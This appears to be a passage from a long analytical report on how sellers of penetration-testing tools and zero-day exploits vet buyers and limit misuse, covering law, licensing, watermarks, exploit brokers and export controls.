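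The word "primarily" was a compromise. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains that limiting the offence to tools with no lawful use would have made it too hard to prove, while covering every tool would have made guilt depend entirely on the supplier's intent. An exploit framework is still hard to classify, because it works the same way for a tester and a thief.

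Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool intending someone to use it for computer crime, or "believing that it is likely" that someone will. The maximum sentence for either offence is two years in prison. The second is the bigger risk for a vendor of penetration-testing tools, which could commit it without wanting a crime to happen, just by selling to a customer it believed to be a criminal.

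A seller who avoids asking about his customers takes a risk, even though the prosecution must prove belief and mere suspicion is not enough. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to look at what a tool does and "what, if any, thought the suspect gave to who would use it". Its example contrasts a tool circulated to a "closed and vetted list" of security professionals with one that the author posted openly. Such a list would help a tool's author avoid prosecution in England today, though Farmer and Venema rejected one in 1995 as arbitrary and unfair.

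The Crown Prosecution Service also gives prosecutors five questions for judging whether criminal use was likely:

- Did the developer make the tool primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose of committing a computer misuse offence?
- Is it available on a wide commercial scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a large number of installations?
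- In what context did someone use it to commit the offence, compared with its original purpose?

These questions suit Cobalt Strike, a commercial product with many lawful users, but are awkward for a tool like Nighthawk. MDSec sells only to established red teams, so Nighthawk does badly on wide availability and probably on the number of installations, though it fits the example of the closed list very well. A prosecutor would presumably see the sense in MDSec's policy, but the five questions partly favour a company that sells to more people.

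The wording of the first question is also odd, because a tool's "primary" purpose need not be its "sole" one. The phrase comes from the original guidelines, which the government issued after lobbying by the security industry, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported. Some commentators had worried that the law could cover web browsers, because a browser is enough to get into a badly protected machine. Prosecutors later added public-interest factors, such as the damage to the victim, which the CyberUp Campaign criticised in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020). These factors are of little use to a vendor deciding whether to approve a buyer, because they help prosecutors assess a crime that has already happened.

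American export guidance from BIS also tells firms not to "self-blind", or keep themselves deliberately ignorant, for example by instructing sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. One employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. A policy of avoiding bad news would usually make the penalty worse.

In both countries, a vendor is safer if it has questioned the customer. A plausible answer on file probably protects the vendor even if the customer lied, as long as nothing else about the customer looked suspicious, but a false answer does not protect the people whose networks the customer might attack.

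### Two kinds of error

A screen can approve a criminal or refuse an honest applicant. The following numbers are invented because no vendor has published real ones. Of 1,000 enquiries, 20 are hostile. The vendor's screen stops 90% of the hostile ones and refuses 10% of the honest ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Honest | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Total | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

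The screen reduces the share of hostile customers from one in 50 to about one in 440. But 98 of the 116 people it refuses are honest, because honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more refusals than there are hostile applicants.

A stricter screen stops few additional criminals and refuses many more honest applicants. If the vendor stopped 95% of hostile applicants but refused 20% of honest ones, one criminal would get through instead of two, and the vendor would turn away 196 honest applicants instead of 98. This is worth doing only if one more criminal with the product would do more harm than 98 more refusals. That might be true of an unusually dangerous tool, because a criminal can pass copies on. It probably isn't true of a product whose exploits are mostly in Metasploit already.

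Asking an applicant another question is often better than raising the standard for everyone. Suppose the vendor questions all 116 applicants it was about to refuse, and their explanations clear 78 of the honest ones and, wrongly, one criminal. It now refuses 20 honest applicants and lets three criminals through. BIS's advice to inquire about red flags and Mudge's advice to resolve them with the applicant both allow for this. It takes staff time, which a large company can spare more easily than a developer with a day job.

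The example also assumes that each criminal applies once, but the person behind the printer wrote again within days. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a criminal who tries seven times, under new names or with different vendors, has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. A vendor can lower those odds by remembering whom it refused, but applicants can also learn from each refusal and improve their chances. This is a good reason for Mudge to keep his specific red flags secret, although outsiders then can't judge whether the flags are sensible.

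Wrongful refusals fall more heavily on some honest people than on others, as Rapid7's address rules show. Rapid7 had good reason to refuse applicants who typed gibberish or rows of dashes, but it also could not validate addresses in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Cyrillic characters. One of its examples of a bad address was in Chinese and translates as Shui On Centre, 6–8 Harbour Road, Wan Chai, Hong Kong, which looks like an ordinary office address. Rapid7 also asked applicants to leave out accents because they often displayed incorrectly, so a Parisian who spelled her street name correctly could run into problems.

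An honest applicant could usually fix this by retyping her address in plain Latin letters, if she realised what was wrong. A criminal could copy a suitable address from a map. The rule therefore mostly caught people for how they wrote, which has nothing to do with what they would do with Metasploit. The refusal rate could be 10% overall but close to zero in Texas and very high in Taipei.

Vendors give few figures for how many buyers they approved or refused. MDSec says it has rejected "many more approaches" than it has accepted, but gives no numbers. It attributes this to its rule about countries, so most of those it turned away may well have been honest buyers in excluded countries. Nayak's figure of 350 customers covers the applicants Brute Ratel had approved by May 2022, but not those it refused. Fortra, Core Security and Rapid7 give no totals for approvals or refusals in their descriptions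 of screening.

Nobody can tell from a refusal rate how many refusals were correct without knowing how many applicants are hostile. If 200 of the 1,000 enquiries in the example were hostile instead of 20, the same screen would refuse 180 criminals and 80 honest applicants, so most of its refusals would be right. It would also let 20 criminals through. Mudge believed that his process was working, and the printer story is good evidence for that. But he could tell that story only because the applicant gave himself away, and he would not have heard from a hostile applicant who passed.

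Proofpoint, a security company, found Nighthawk in use and warned that criminals might adopt it. MDSec, the tool's vendor, replied that it had seen no abuse of Nighthawk and that the activity came from a legitimate customer's red team. Proofpoint had not asked MDSec about the activity before publishing, and without MDSec's customer records it could not be sure whether the use was legitimate.

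## Price, licence terms and limits built into the software

Screening ends when the vendor hands over the software. After that, the vendor depends on limits it already set in the contract and the program. Price is also a limit, but it takes effect earlier by influencing who applies.

### Price and minimum purchase

MDSec will not sell fewer than three seats of Nighthawk, a seat being a licence for one user. At the 2024 price of $10,000 a seat, the smallest possible order costs $30,000 a year. The rule excludes individuals, contractors and one-person red teams, and MDSec has taken public criticism for it on social media. It defends the rule as part of distributing the product responsibly. It finds vetting much easier when the price and the minimum have already put off most applicants other than serious, established red teams. (It admits that these are also the customers it most wants.)

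This is plausible, since an established firm has staff, clients and accounts that a vendor can look up, while an honest freelancer may have little more than a website. But many criminals can afford a high price. Take the 1,000 enquiries from the invented example in the last section, 980 honest and 20 hostile. Suppose a three-seat minimum discourages 600 of the honest applicants but only five of the hostile ones, because the other 15 expect to earn the money back. The vendor now has 395 enquiries to read and can spend more time on each, but about one in 26 is hostile, up from one in 50. The minimum helps only if the vendor uses the saved time to check the remaining applicants more carefully.

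Cobalt Strike is cheaper than Nighthawk. At Fortra's advertised US prices, one user could have both Cobalt Strike and the Basic edition of Core Impact for $12,990 a year, less than half the price of the smallest Nighthawk order. SiliconANGLE (2020) put the price of Cobalt Strike at $3,500 a year and reported that hacking groups had either paid for it or used a pirated copy. A higher price would not have stopped the groups using pirated copies, and it might have made piracy more attractive to those that paid.

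### Keys that list the permitted targets

Klaus had built a limit on scanning into ISS 2.0 in 1994, and his company was still using keys to limit scanning five years later. According to *Internet Scanner Version 6.0 Release Notes* (1999), the program scanned only the computer it was running on until the user installed a larger key, which they had to request from the company's sales staff by email or telephone. The notes do not explain whether the larger key listed particular addresses or only limited how many could be scanned.

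ISS could distribute the scanner widely because it had to control only the keys. Version 6.0 came on the CD of the Windows 2000 Professional Resource Kit, so anyone with the disc had a copy.

The manuals for SAINT, another commercial scanner, show more clearly how a key could list targets. SAINT Corporation's *SAINT 8 Security Suite Ubuntu Operating System Installation Guide* (2014) describes how the customer logged in to the company's website, generated a key and pasted it into the program. In its user manual, the company recommends a discovery scan for "figuring out which IP addresses to put in your key". A discovery scan needs no key because it only finds the machines that are switched on. Several of SAINT's other penetration-testing levels run exploits, and one continues until it has full control of the target. The key therefore seems to have limited which machines a customer could break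 into, as well as which they could scan.

An address list can match the owner's written permission machine by machine. A key that covered only Tarn Freight's office network and web servers would have kept a careless tester away from the warehouse conveyor. Testing the wrong machine can be expensive. *Internet Scanner Version 6.0 Release Notes* warns that one of the scanner's checks will crash any unpatched machine. A thief who stole the program and Tarn's key could attack only Tarn, as long as the program still enforced the list.

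But somebody has to check that the listed addresses belong to the customer. The steps for generating a key in SAINT's installation guide don't ask the customer to prove this, though the company may have checked it itself. If it didn't, a customer who had lied during screening could lie again, although this time the vendor would have a record of the intended targets.

Address lists also suit some customers better than others. A company that scans its own network can list its addresses once and rarely change them, while a consultancy needs a new key for every client. The list restricts use less inside a client's network, because organisations usually number their internal machines from the same few reserved ranges, so the same address can exist in thousands of companies. A red team often doesn't know at the start which machines it will reach, and finding out is part of the exercise.

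Many vendors limit the number of targets mainly to set the price. O'Reilly's *Using SAINT and SAINTexploit* gives older one-year prices for SAINT of $425 for 10 machines ($42.50 each) and $1,885 for 250 ($7.54 each). Carson & SAINT includes 64 "unique targets" in the basic subscription and charges for more. Beyond Security's *You can have only one default license error message* explains that most licences for its scanner, beSECURE, limit how many addresses the customer scans but not which ones. Such limits protect the seller's income but do little to protect anyone else, because a dishonest customer can use all 64 targets on other people's machines.

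Immunity sold CANVAS with its full source code and set no limit on target addresses. Customers could have removed such a limit by editing the source code. They could also adapt the product to each job, but Immunity gave up most of its technical control after the sale. The low price can't have stopped many people from buying CANVAS either.

### Trials

A vendor usually knows less about people who ask for a trial than about paying customers, and it has no payment to trace. MDSec considers self-hosted trials, which run on the applicant's own computers, one of the most likely ways for a product to leak, and cites Cobalt Strike as an example.

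Makers of scanners can let applicants try the whole product on very few targets. O'Reilly describes a 15-day trial of SAINT that scanned only two addresses. The default licence for AppScan, a website scanner, covers a single site that AppScan's makers built for testing, according to HCL Software's *IBM License*. The site is full of deliberate flaws, so an honest applicant can see what AppScan finds without the licence letting a thief scan other websites.

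This would not work as well for a command-and-control framework, because buyers are paying largely for its ability to go unnoticed on a well-defended network. Fortra makes the trial version of Cobalt Strike easier for defenders to detect than the licensed product. That makes the trial less useful to criminals, but also to honest red teams that want to know whether Cobalt Strike can get past their clients' defences. The trial also still runs on the applicant's computer, where a skilled attacker may be able to restore what Fortra removed.

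MDSec does not hand out trial copies of Nighthawk. Most prospective buyers get the online demonstration. On the rare occasions when a vetted buyer insists on trying the product, MDSec gives them access to an isolated lab on its own computers. The buyer first signs a non-disclosure agreement and promises not to take the product or its files out of the lab, or reverse-engineer it there. MDSec has added technical controls against leaks in case the buyer breaks these promises or makes a mistake.

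The lab is a form of hosted access, in which people use software on the provider's computers without receiving a copy. MDSec can close the lab at any time, and the visitor then has nothing to run. But MDSec offers the lab only for evaluation. Paying customers download Nighthawk and run it themselves, probably because few of them would want a supplier's computers to hold live connections into their clients' networks.

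### Authorisation files

Cobalt Strike will not start without an encrypted authorisation file that contains details of the customer's licence. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains how it works. The customer runs an update program to fetch the file from Fortra's server. The team server, the part of Cobalt Strike that directs the implants, checks the file when it starts and again at 10 o'clock every morning. Users see warnings from 45 days before the licence expires. If the licence expires while the team server is running, the server shuts down 14 days later. The grace period is presumably there so that red teams in the middle of an exercise don't lose control of implants on a client's machines and have trouble removing them.

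Since version 4.9, each authorisation file has worked with only one version of Cobalt Strike. Someone who steals the software and its file can't use that file to run the next release, so the stolen copy gets older while defenders learn to recognise it. The file doesn't stop anyone from using a cracked copy, which has been altered to run without a valid licence.

Fortra also seems unable to cancel a file it has already issued. The file carries its own expiry date, and customers may copy it to networks with no internet connection, where Fortra can't reach it. If Fortra discovered in March that a customer licensed until December was a criminal, it could refuse further updates, but the customer's existing copy would apparently keep working until December. MDSec reserves the right to revoke misused Nighthawk licences but does not explain how it would disable an installed copy.

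### Watermarks and what they prove

A watermark is a marker in a copy of the software, or in the files it produces, that identifies the licensed customer. Since version 3.9, Cobalt Strike has put a customer number into the payload files it generates, and Fortra tells defenders how to find it. The number is always zero in trial versions, so a defender can tell that a file came from a trial but not whose.

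MDSec makes every build of Nighthawk different. Several kinds of watermark let it trace both the files Nighthawk generates and parts of the framework itself back to the customer. MDSec keeps the details secret, so a thief can't be sure of having removed every watermark, but a defender who finds a Nighthawk file has to ask MDSec which watermarks it contains. Cobalt Strike's watermarks are numbers that defenders can compare between incidents themselves, but a thief also knows what to look for.

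Cobalt Strike does not send the customer number over the network, so a defender who has only records of network traffic cannot read it. One customer can also have several numbers, because Fortra issues an authorisation file with a new number each time the customer runs the update program. A red team can use a different file on each team server, perhaps so that a defender who has identified one server can't use its number to recognise the others.

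When Tarn's security staff discover the intrusion on day six, they could read the number in the Beacon file they find and ask the testing firm whether it is theirs. If it matches, they are probably looking at the exercise they paid for. But if a thief had already copied the firm's software and authorisation file, the thief's Beacon would carry the same number, because the number identifies the authorisation file used to make the payload, not who used it.

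An altered copy is even harder to interpret, because whoever changed the program may have removed the number or replaced it with another customer's. Other evidence is therefore needed to support a match, and no one can be ruled out just because the number is missing. The testing firm's logs would help Tarn most, since they should show whether the firm was working on that server at that time.

A watermark can alert the vendor to a leak, but it is weaker as proof of a crime. If one customer's number turns up in attacks on a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Milan, either the customer is attacking people, it has lost control of its copy, or someone has forged its number. The vendor can't tell which from the number, but it knows which customer to contact first.

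Outside investigators can't easily find out which customer the number belongs to. Fortra generally gives non-public information about customers to third parties only in response to a subpoena, court order or other valid legal process. MDSec invites security companies to ask whether suspicious activity is legitimate, and offers to help without naming the customer. This could keep a defender from mistaking a red team for a criminal gang, if the defender asks before publishing.

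### Software that does not report back

Fortra says that Cobalt Strike does not "phone home" except to get updates. The company can therefore tell that a customer ran the update program, but not that the customer put Beacon on a hospital's server. If the customer did so without permission, Fortra would have to learn about it from somebody else, such as the hospital, a security researcher or the police.

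Customers have good reasons for not wanting Cobalt Strike to send reports to its vendor, Fortra. The reports would reveal which companies were undergoing tests and perhaps which of their machines the testers had entered. Anyone who broke into Fortra could then steal a list of weakly defended networks. Some customers also use Cobalt Strike on networks with no internet connection, where it could not send reports.

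Reporting would not catch many thieves either, because someone who can alter a copy to run without a licence can probably also stop it from sending reports. Most of the reports Fortra received would therefore come from honest customers. Reporting might still expose an approved customer who misused an unaltered copy, which is the kind of misuse Fortra's other controls are worst at detecting. SAINT Corporation knew more about its customers in this respect, because they had to choose their target addresses before an attack.

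### What the contract adds

Fortra uses a general contract, the Master Solutions Agreement, for its products. It also has a separate *End User License Agreement for Offensive Security Solutions*, and terms for a specific product can override the general ones, so some details may differ for Cobalt Strike. On the main points, the general contract resembles Core Security's *End-User License Agreement* (2017) for its own products.

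| Subject | Core Security, 2017 | Fortra's general contract |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Customer guarantees that it has authority to access the systems and their data | Customer may not affect information or systems without permission from their owner, operator or administrator |
| Users | Limited to the number of seats bought; work for outside clients needs an "External Consulting" licence | Employees and approved contractors with their own login details |
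| Transfer | Customer may not transfer the licence | Only with Fortra's written consent, which it may refuse at its sole discretion |
| Tampering | No reverse engineering and no defeating of built-in limits | No reverse engineering or modification |

Without the transfer rule, a testing firm that went out of business could sell its licence to a buyer Fortra had never screened. When Fortra consents to a transfer, it may charge a fee, and the customer must remove the software from the old machines. Under Core Security's consulting rule, Tarn's testers could not have used an ordinary licence for the job.

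Fortra can also audit its customers, which partly makes up for the lack of reporting. Its staff, or an outside auditor bound to secrecy, may check during business hours whether a customer is following the agreement. The customer must keep the records needed for this, and must cover the cost if the audit finds a breach. An auditor could ask the testing firm for Tarn's written authorisation and compare it with the firm's logs. But Fortra first needs a reason to audit that firm rather than another, and a criminal can produce false logs or stop responding.

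Fortra must normally give a customer who seriously breaks the agreement written notice and 30 days to fix the breach before it can end the contract. That would be far too long if the customer were attacking hospitals, so Fortra also reserves the right to suspend or end access immediately if it merely believes a customer is in breach. It can do the same to customers who use a product for research and development or quality assurance of their own products. Read literally, this could include an antivirus company that tests its software against Cobalt Strike, a use defenders should welcome.

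A buyer who lied during screening will also lie when he accepts the contract. The contract still lets Fortra cut him off without arguing about what he was allowed to do, and ask a court to order him to stop. If one of his victims sues Fortra over his unauthorised use, he must defend the company and pay the damages. These rights are useful against a real testing firm whose employee has used Beacon to break into a former employer. They are of very little use against a shell company that closed the week after the sale, and the contract doesn't bind a thief with a stolen copy, because he never accepted it.

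The contract also limits Fortra's liability to the customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. A hospital that a customer attacks has not agreed to that limit. If the hospital sued Fortra and won, Fortra could try to recover the money from the customer, but would get back only what the customer could pay.

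## Exploits for flaws that had no patch

Most of the exploits in a product like CANVAS are for flaws that already have a patch. Immunity's *CANVAS Early Updates* lists well over a hundred exploits and test programs that the company released between 2014 and 2022. Most of them concern flaws that were already public, and some were old. In July 2014, for example, Immunity added an exploit for a Firefox flaw with a 2011 number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

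A zero-day has no patch, and if the seller of the exploit has not told the software's maker about the flaw, nobody is working on one.

### Early access for subscribers

Immunity sold advance knowledge of flaws through its Vulnerability Sharing Club without telling the software makers. Gray (2005), in *Are vulnerable times responsible times?*, reported that club members learned of a flaw in Apple's operating system in June 2004. Immunity published the details the following January, still without warning Apple, so Apple's customers learned of the flaw when they had no way to fix it.

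Members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Sturgeon (2005), in *Security experts hit out at "unethical" bug finder*, quoted Drew Copley of eEye, a rival that reported flaws to makers, who asked what would stop an organised criminal group from signing one too. The fee probably wouldn't have. Aitel himself said in Forbes' *Hackers and brokers* (2007) that the black market might offer $300,000 for a flaw, which is three times the price of a full membership. A satisfied customer of Aitel's told Gray that the club was ethical as long as members signed the agreement, and that information had leaked from CERT's members as well. (CANVAS itself leaked in 2021.)

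Other companies sold packs of extra exploits that ran inside CANVAS. Gleg, a small Moscow firm founded by Evgeny Legerov, sold one called VulnDisco. Legerov later sold VulnDisco through another Moscow company, Intevydis. Immunity offered a discount to customers who bought these packs together with CANVAS.

In February 2012, Immunity employee McGeorge (2012) told a public mailing list in *MySQL 5.5.20 0day* that the latest VulnDisco pack contained a zero-day exploit for MySQL, a widely used database. The exploit worked remotely and without a password, and anyone interested could email Immunity for a quote. He offered it as a practical example for a debate about the ethics of selling exploits. It is a good example, although Immunity may have questioned the people who wrote in.

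Exodus Intelligence, which sells research on unpatched flaws, later chose a compromise. Under its *2021 Disclosure Policy*, it tells a product's maker about a flaw six months after it tells subscribers. The prices below come from Gray, the New York Times article *A Lively Market, Legal and Not, for Software Bugs* (2007) and Fortune (2016).

| Subscription | Customers | Price | Confidentiality | Did the seller tell the maker? |
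|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability Sharing Club (Immunity), 2005 | Companies | $100,000, or $50,000 for smaller ones | Non-disclosure agreement | No, unless the maker was a customer |
| CANVAS Early Updates (Immunity), 2014–2022 | CANVAS customers | – | – | Most flaws were already public |
| VulnDisco (Gleg), 2007–2008 | About a dozen companies | From $10,000 | Apparently required | No |
| VulnDisco (Intevydis), 2010–2012 | CANVAS users | Quote on request | – | No |
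| Exodus Intelligence | Security companies, penetration testers, governments | From $200,000 a year | – | After six months, under the 2021 policy |

### Gleg and RealPlayer

On 16 December 2007 Gleg gave its subscribers an exploit for RealPlayer 11, a popular music and video player. *0day RealPlayer exploit demo* (Legerov, 2008) announced a video of the exploit on 1 January. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency response team, issued a warning, and RealNetworks, which makes RealPlayer, said it was investigating, according to *Russian Firm Demos RealPlayer Zero-Day Exploit* (Naraine, 2008). The Register's *RealPlayer users warned over unpatched vuln* (2008) reported that RealNetworks also criticised Gleg for not giving it a chance to fix the flaw first.

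RealNetworks needed the technical details, because a video can show that an attack works without showing which part of the program is at fault. Its vice president Jeff Chasen told Naraine (2008), in *Caught in a (Real) Security Bind*, that the company had repeatedly asked Gleg for them and that Gleg said it needed more time. The CERT Coordination Center also asked and did not get them. Legerov confirmed that he was refusing, saying that software makers had treated him badly when he tried to work with them and that he needed a few months of exclusivity to protect his customers. He also claimed to have two more exploits for RealPlayer.

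An administrator with access to the pack confirmed to Naraine that the exploit was real and that playing a corrupted song file was enough to give an attacker control of the computer. The administrator asked not to be named, citing confidentiality, and so presumably wasn't free to pass the details to RealNetworks either. Chad Dougherty of the CERT Coordination Center suggested that people who bought such packs for legitimate reasons should demand a contractual right to contact the maker of the flawed software. Customers would have given up very little under such a term, but Gleg would have lost its exclusivity.

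Aitel thought that companies like RealNetworks should subscribe, since the fee was "a drop in the bucket for them". At Gleg's prices that was true of one pack, but a software maker would have had to buy every pack on the market to be safe. His advice is also hard to reconcile with Legerov's reason for refusing, because the other subscribers would still have lost their exclusive exploit if RealNetworks had subscribed and repaired the flaw in January.

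The flaw was still unpatched on 10 March, 12 weeks after subscribers received the exploit, according to Naraine (2008), in *RealPlayer Bitten Hard by ActiveX Bug*. It is unclear when or whether the exposure ended. OpenCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2008-0098* (2008), still lists no fix, though RealNetworks may have removed the flaw later without knowing it. None of Naraine's three reports mentions an attack that used the flaw, so possibly nobody was harmed.

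RealNetworks might have been slow even if Gleg had cooperated. iDefense (2010), a company that buys flaws and reports them to software makers, first contacted RealNetworks about a different flaw in RealPlayer 11 on 11 January 2008, during the dispute. iDefense announced the repair on 1 February 2010. By iDefense's dates, RealNetworks took exactly a year to reply, which may be a typing error. But in October 2007, RealNetworks had quickly released two updates for flaws that attackers were already using.

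### Did customers need the exploits?

Legerov said his customers used the exploits to study bad programming, look for holes in their networks and write signatures, the patterns a detection system uses to recognise attacks. Suppose Tarn Freight's testers had used the RealPlayer exploit in early 2008. Tarn could not have patched the flaw, but it could have removed RealPlayer from its office computers. It would also have learned whether its staff could spot an intruder who came in by an unknown route.

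Both results are useful, but Tarn could have had them without a zero-day. A plain warning about RealPlayer would have been enough reason to remove it. Tarn could have tested its staff by giving the testers access to one office computer to start from. The exploit was most valuable for writing signatures and for convincing a sceptical manager. Gleg had about a dozen customers who could benefit from this, while Chasen was worried about millions of RealPlayer users.

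Software makers generally replied that people who found flaws should tell them first and wait. George Stathakopoulos, Microsoft's chief security engineer, told Gray that researchers should give customers time to install updates, and that he wanted at least 90 days before anyone released even demonstration code. Makers also had a selfish reason to want this, because it let them work at their own pace. In *Security experts hit out at "unethical" bugfinder*, the security researcher Halvar (2005) pointed out that makers paid nothing when a flaw hurt their customers and got free testing from the people who found it. He saw only two ways to change that: make them liable for the damage, or create a market where they had to pay to learn about flaws early.

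This is a good argument against the makers but a weaker defence of Immunity and Gleg. While a seller waits for the maker to pay, the maker's customers bear most of the risk and have no say in the negotiation.

Some buyers paid researchers for flaws and still told the maker. iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, then run by the security company TippingPoint, reported the flaws they bought, gave their own customers temporary protection and otherwise kept quiet until the patch came out. Krebs on Security (2010) counted 62 reports from the two programmes among about 175 flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2009. Legerov had sold flaws to both programmes anonymously, and said a good researcher could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month that way. But by 2010 he had stopped contacting makers himself, calling it a waste of time. He gave the example of a RealPlayer flaw that was still awaiting publication two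 years after he reported it.

### VUPEN's list of countries

VUPEN, a French company, sold exploits to governments and kept them from the makers of the flawed software. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said he would not share a Chrome exploit with Google "for even $1 million", according to EFF, the digital rights group. A subscription cost $100,000 a year, Gizmodo reported, and single exploits often cost far more.

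Bekrar described his limits on customers in several ways. In March 2012 he said in Threatpost's *Chaouki Bekrar*, "We only sell to democracies." Greenberg (2012), a Forbes profile from the same month excerpted in Little Green Footballs' *Meet the Hackers Who Sell Spies the Tools to Crack Your PC*, gave the limit as NATO governments and "NATO partners", with internal checks to filter out undemocratic countries. In 2013 Dark Reading listed the permitted customers as police and intelligence agencies in countries that were members or partners of NATO, ANZUS (the security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States) or ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states).

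These limits differ. ASEAN's members include Vietnam, a one-party state, and Burma, which Greenberg named in Public Radio Tulsa's *Hacking For Sale* (2012) as an eligible country with a poor human rights record. Whether such governments could buy exploits therefore depended on the company's internal checks, which nobody outside the company could inspect.

VUPEN also made buyers promise not to reveal or resell its exploits. Bekrar admitted to Greenberg that the exploits could still end up in the wrong hands, and compared the problem to selling weapons. Besides dealing with state agencies, VUPEN had been selling exploits, mostly for older flaws, to Hacking Team since at least 2009. Hacking Team was an Italian company that made surveillance software for governments.

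### Netragard and Hacking Team

Netragard, an American testing firm, also ran a brokerage that bought exploits from researchers and resold them. Its chief executive, Adriel Desautels, said in *Cyberwar's Secret Trade* (2013) that he sold only within the United States and rigorously vetted everyone he dealt with. His prices had ranged from $16,000 to more than $250,000.

In July 2015 somebody broke into Hacking Team and published its emails. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* (2015) used them to reconstruct how the company bought exploits. Hacking Team dealt with Netragard through an American company, CICOM USA, and paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit.

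The emails show that Netragard knew about CICOM's arrangement with Hacking Team and agreed to it. When Hacking Team fell out with CICOM, Desautels began dealing with the Italian company directly. In March 2015 he wrote to them, "We do understand who your customers are both afar and in the US", and said he was comfortable with the relationship. Citizen Lab, a research group, had reported in 2012 that Hacking Team's software had been used against activists in the United Arab Emirates.

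After the break-in, Desautels called the sale an exception to his American-only rule and said he had tightened his vetting, Threatpost reported. He then closed the brokerage. In *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down*, Netragard explained that it "could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers" and said it had not known that Hacking Team was selling to questionable parties. The latter claim seems inconsistent with the March email, though Desautels may have known about only some of the customers. According to Tsyrklevich, Desautels later restarted the programme.

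Hacking Team was a real company with an ordinary commercial reason to buy, but it supplied exploits to its own customers as part of its surveillance product. The final users were governments that Netragard had never screened, and checking Hacking Team more carefully would not have identified them. MDSec's question about where the end users are is meant to address this problem, but it works only if the seller is willing to lose the sale over the answer.

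The contracts also gave sellers a financial reason not to report flaws to the software's makers. For an exploit costing more than $40,000, Netragard's buyers paid half the price first and the rest in two instalments, and they paid less if the maker patched the flaw before the last instalment. Hacking Team bought one exploit for Adobe Flash from a Russian freelancer in January 2014, and Adobe did not discover the flaw until the emails came out 18 months later.

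### Brokers in 2025 and 2026

Screening a company's buyers does not stop a dishonest insider from selling its exploits to someone else. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, notes that Operation Zero says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, which is nearly the reverse of VUPEN's old rule.

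The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) describes a code of practice for states that came out of an initiative called the Pall Mall Process in April 2025. States that endorse the code commit to using export controls to reduce irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Because the code is voluntary and addressed to states, a broker's duties still depend on the law of the country it works from.

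The Zero Day Initiative, now owned by TrendAI, screens the researchers who sell to it because, it says, it needs to avoid known malicious actors and illegal groups. It also says it keeps flaws exclusive until a patch is available so that everyone is protected, including people who are not TrendAI customers. Its list of buyers matters less than a broker's because it aims to get the flaw repaired.

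Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys zero-day exploits to resell and had a $30 million budget for this in 2024, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026). It has also started supplying penetration testers. NDAY Security, which sells automated testing, announced that selected customers would get a feed of Crowdfense's exploits from the second quarter of 2026. The feed covers "N-days", flaws that are already public, so most people at risk from a leaked exploit should be able to install a patch.

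## Export controls and the Wassenaar intrusion-software rules

An American vendor that trusts a foreign buyer may still need the government's permission to export its product. Most penetration-testing tools fall under export controls because they contain encryption, which the United States controlled long before it wrote any export rule about breaking into computers.

### The encryption rule

The US Export Administration Regulations give each controlled type of product a code. The code for encryption software is 5D002, and the Commerce Department classified Cobalt Strike under 5D002.c.1 while Mudge's company still owned the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* explain that testing software typically belongs under 5D002.c.1 if it protects data with standard strong encryption. Password-cracking software goes in a neighbouring part of 5D002.

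Testers need encryption to protect what they find. If the implant on Tarn Freight's payroll server sent its findings across the internet unencrypted, anyone who intercepted the traffic could read them. Most exploits also use encryption to avoid detection, according to Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a set of answers for customers. Metasploit's commercial editions contain encryption, so they fall under the same rule.

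Few sales need an individual licence, because an exception called ENC covers the rest. Under BIS's *License Exception ENC*, the vendor first submits the product for classification. It can then ship immediately to the countries on a list called Supplement 3, mostly American allies, but must wait 30 days before shipping elsewhere. It must also report its sales twice a year, which is probably why Fortra reports its exports of Cobalt Strike to the government.

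After the 30 days, the vendor can sell to private customers anywhere except embargoed countries. Sales to government customers outside the Supplement 3 countries still need a licence. The exception is stricter for software "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" networks, such as Metasploit Pro, than for encrypted network equipment, such as powerful routers. The equipment can be sold without a licence to "less sensitive" government bodies outside those countries, such as public libraries, but the software cannot.

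The allies have received better treatment since at least October 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, stopped distinguishing between government and private customers in the European Union and eight other countries. It kept the distinction elsewhere, presumably because a foreign government is more likely than a bank to use American software for spying.

Rapid7 tells customers that any government body outside the United States and Canada needs an American licence for Metasploit Pro or the Community edition. This is stricter than BIS's *When a license is required*, which exempts a French ministry because France is a listed ally. Rapid7 does not explain the difference. It may have preferred a rule that its staff could apply without looking up each country, but that is hard to reconcile with its statement that it asked applicants only for what the regulations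 required.

### Rapid7 changes its key requests

Until April 2015, people outside the US and Canada could get a key for the free Metasploit Community edition or a trial of Metasploit Pro without a review. Rapid7 announced in *Availability of Metasploit Community & Metasploit Pro Trials Outside US & Canada* that this would end on Sunday 19 April. These applicants would first have to go through Rapid7's export screening, which could take up to 48 hours. The change also applied to other websites that offered the products.

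Rapid7 did not cancel existing keys, but holders would have to go through the new process when their keys expired. Trial keys lasted 14 days and Community keys a year, so some foreign officials could have kept using the Community edition until the spring of 2016.

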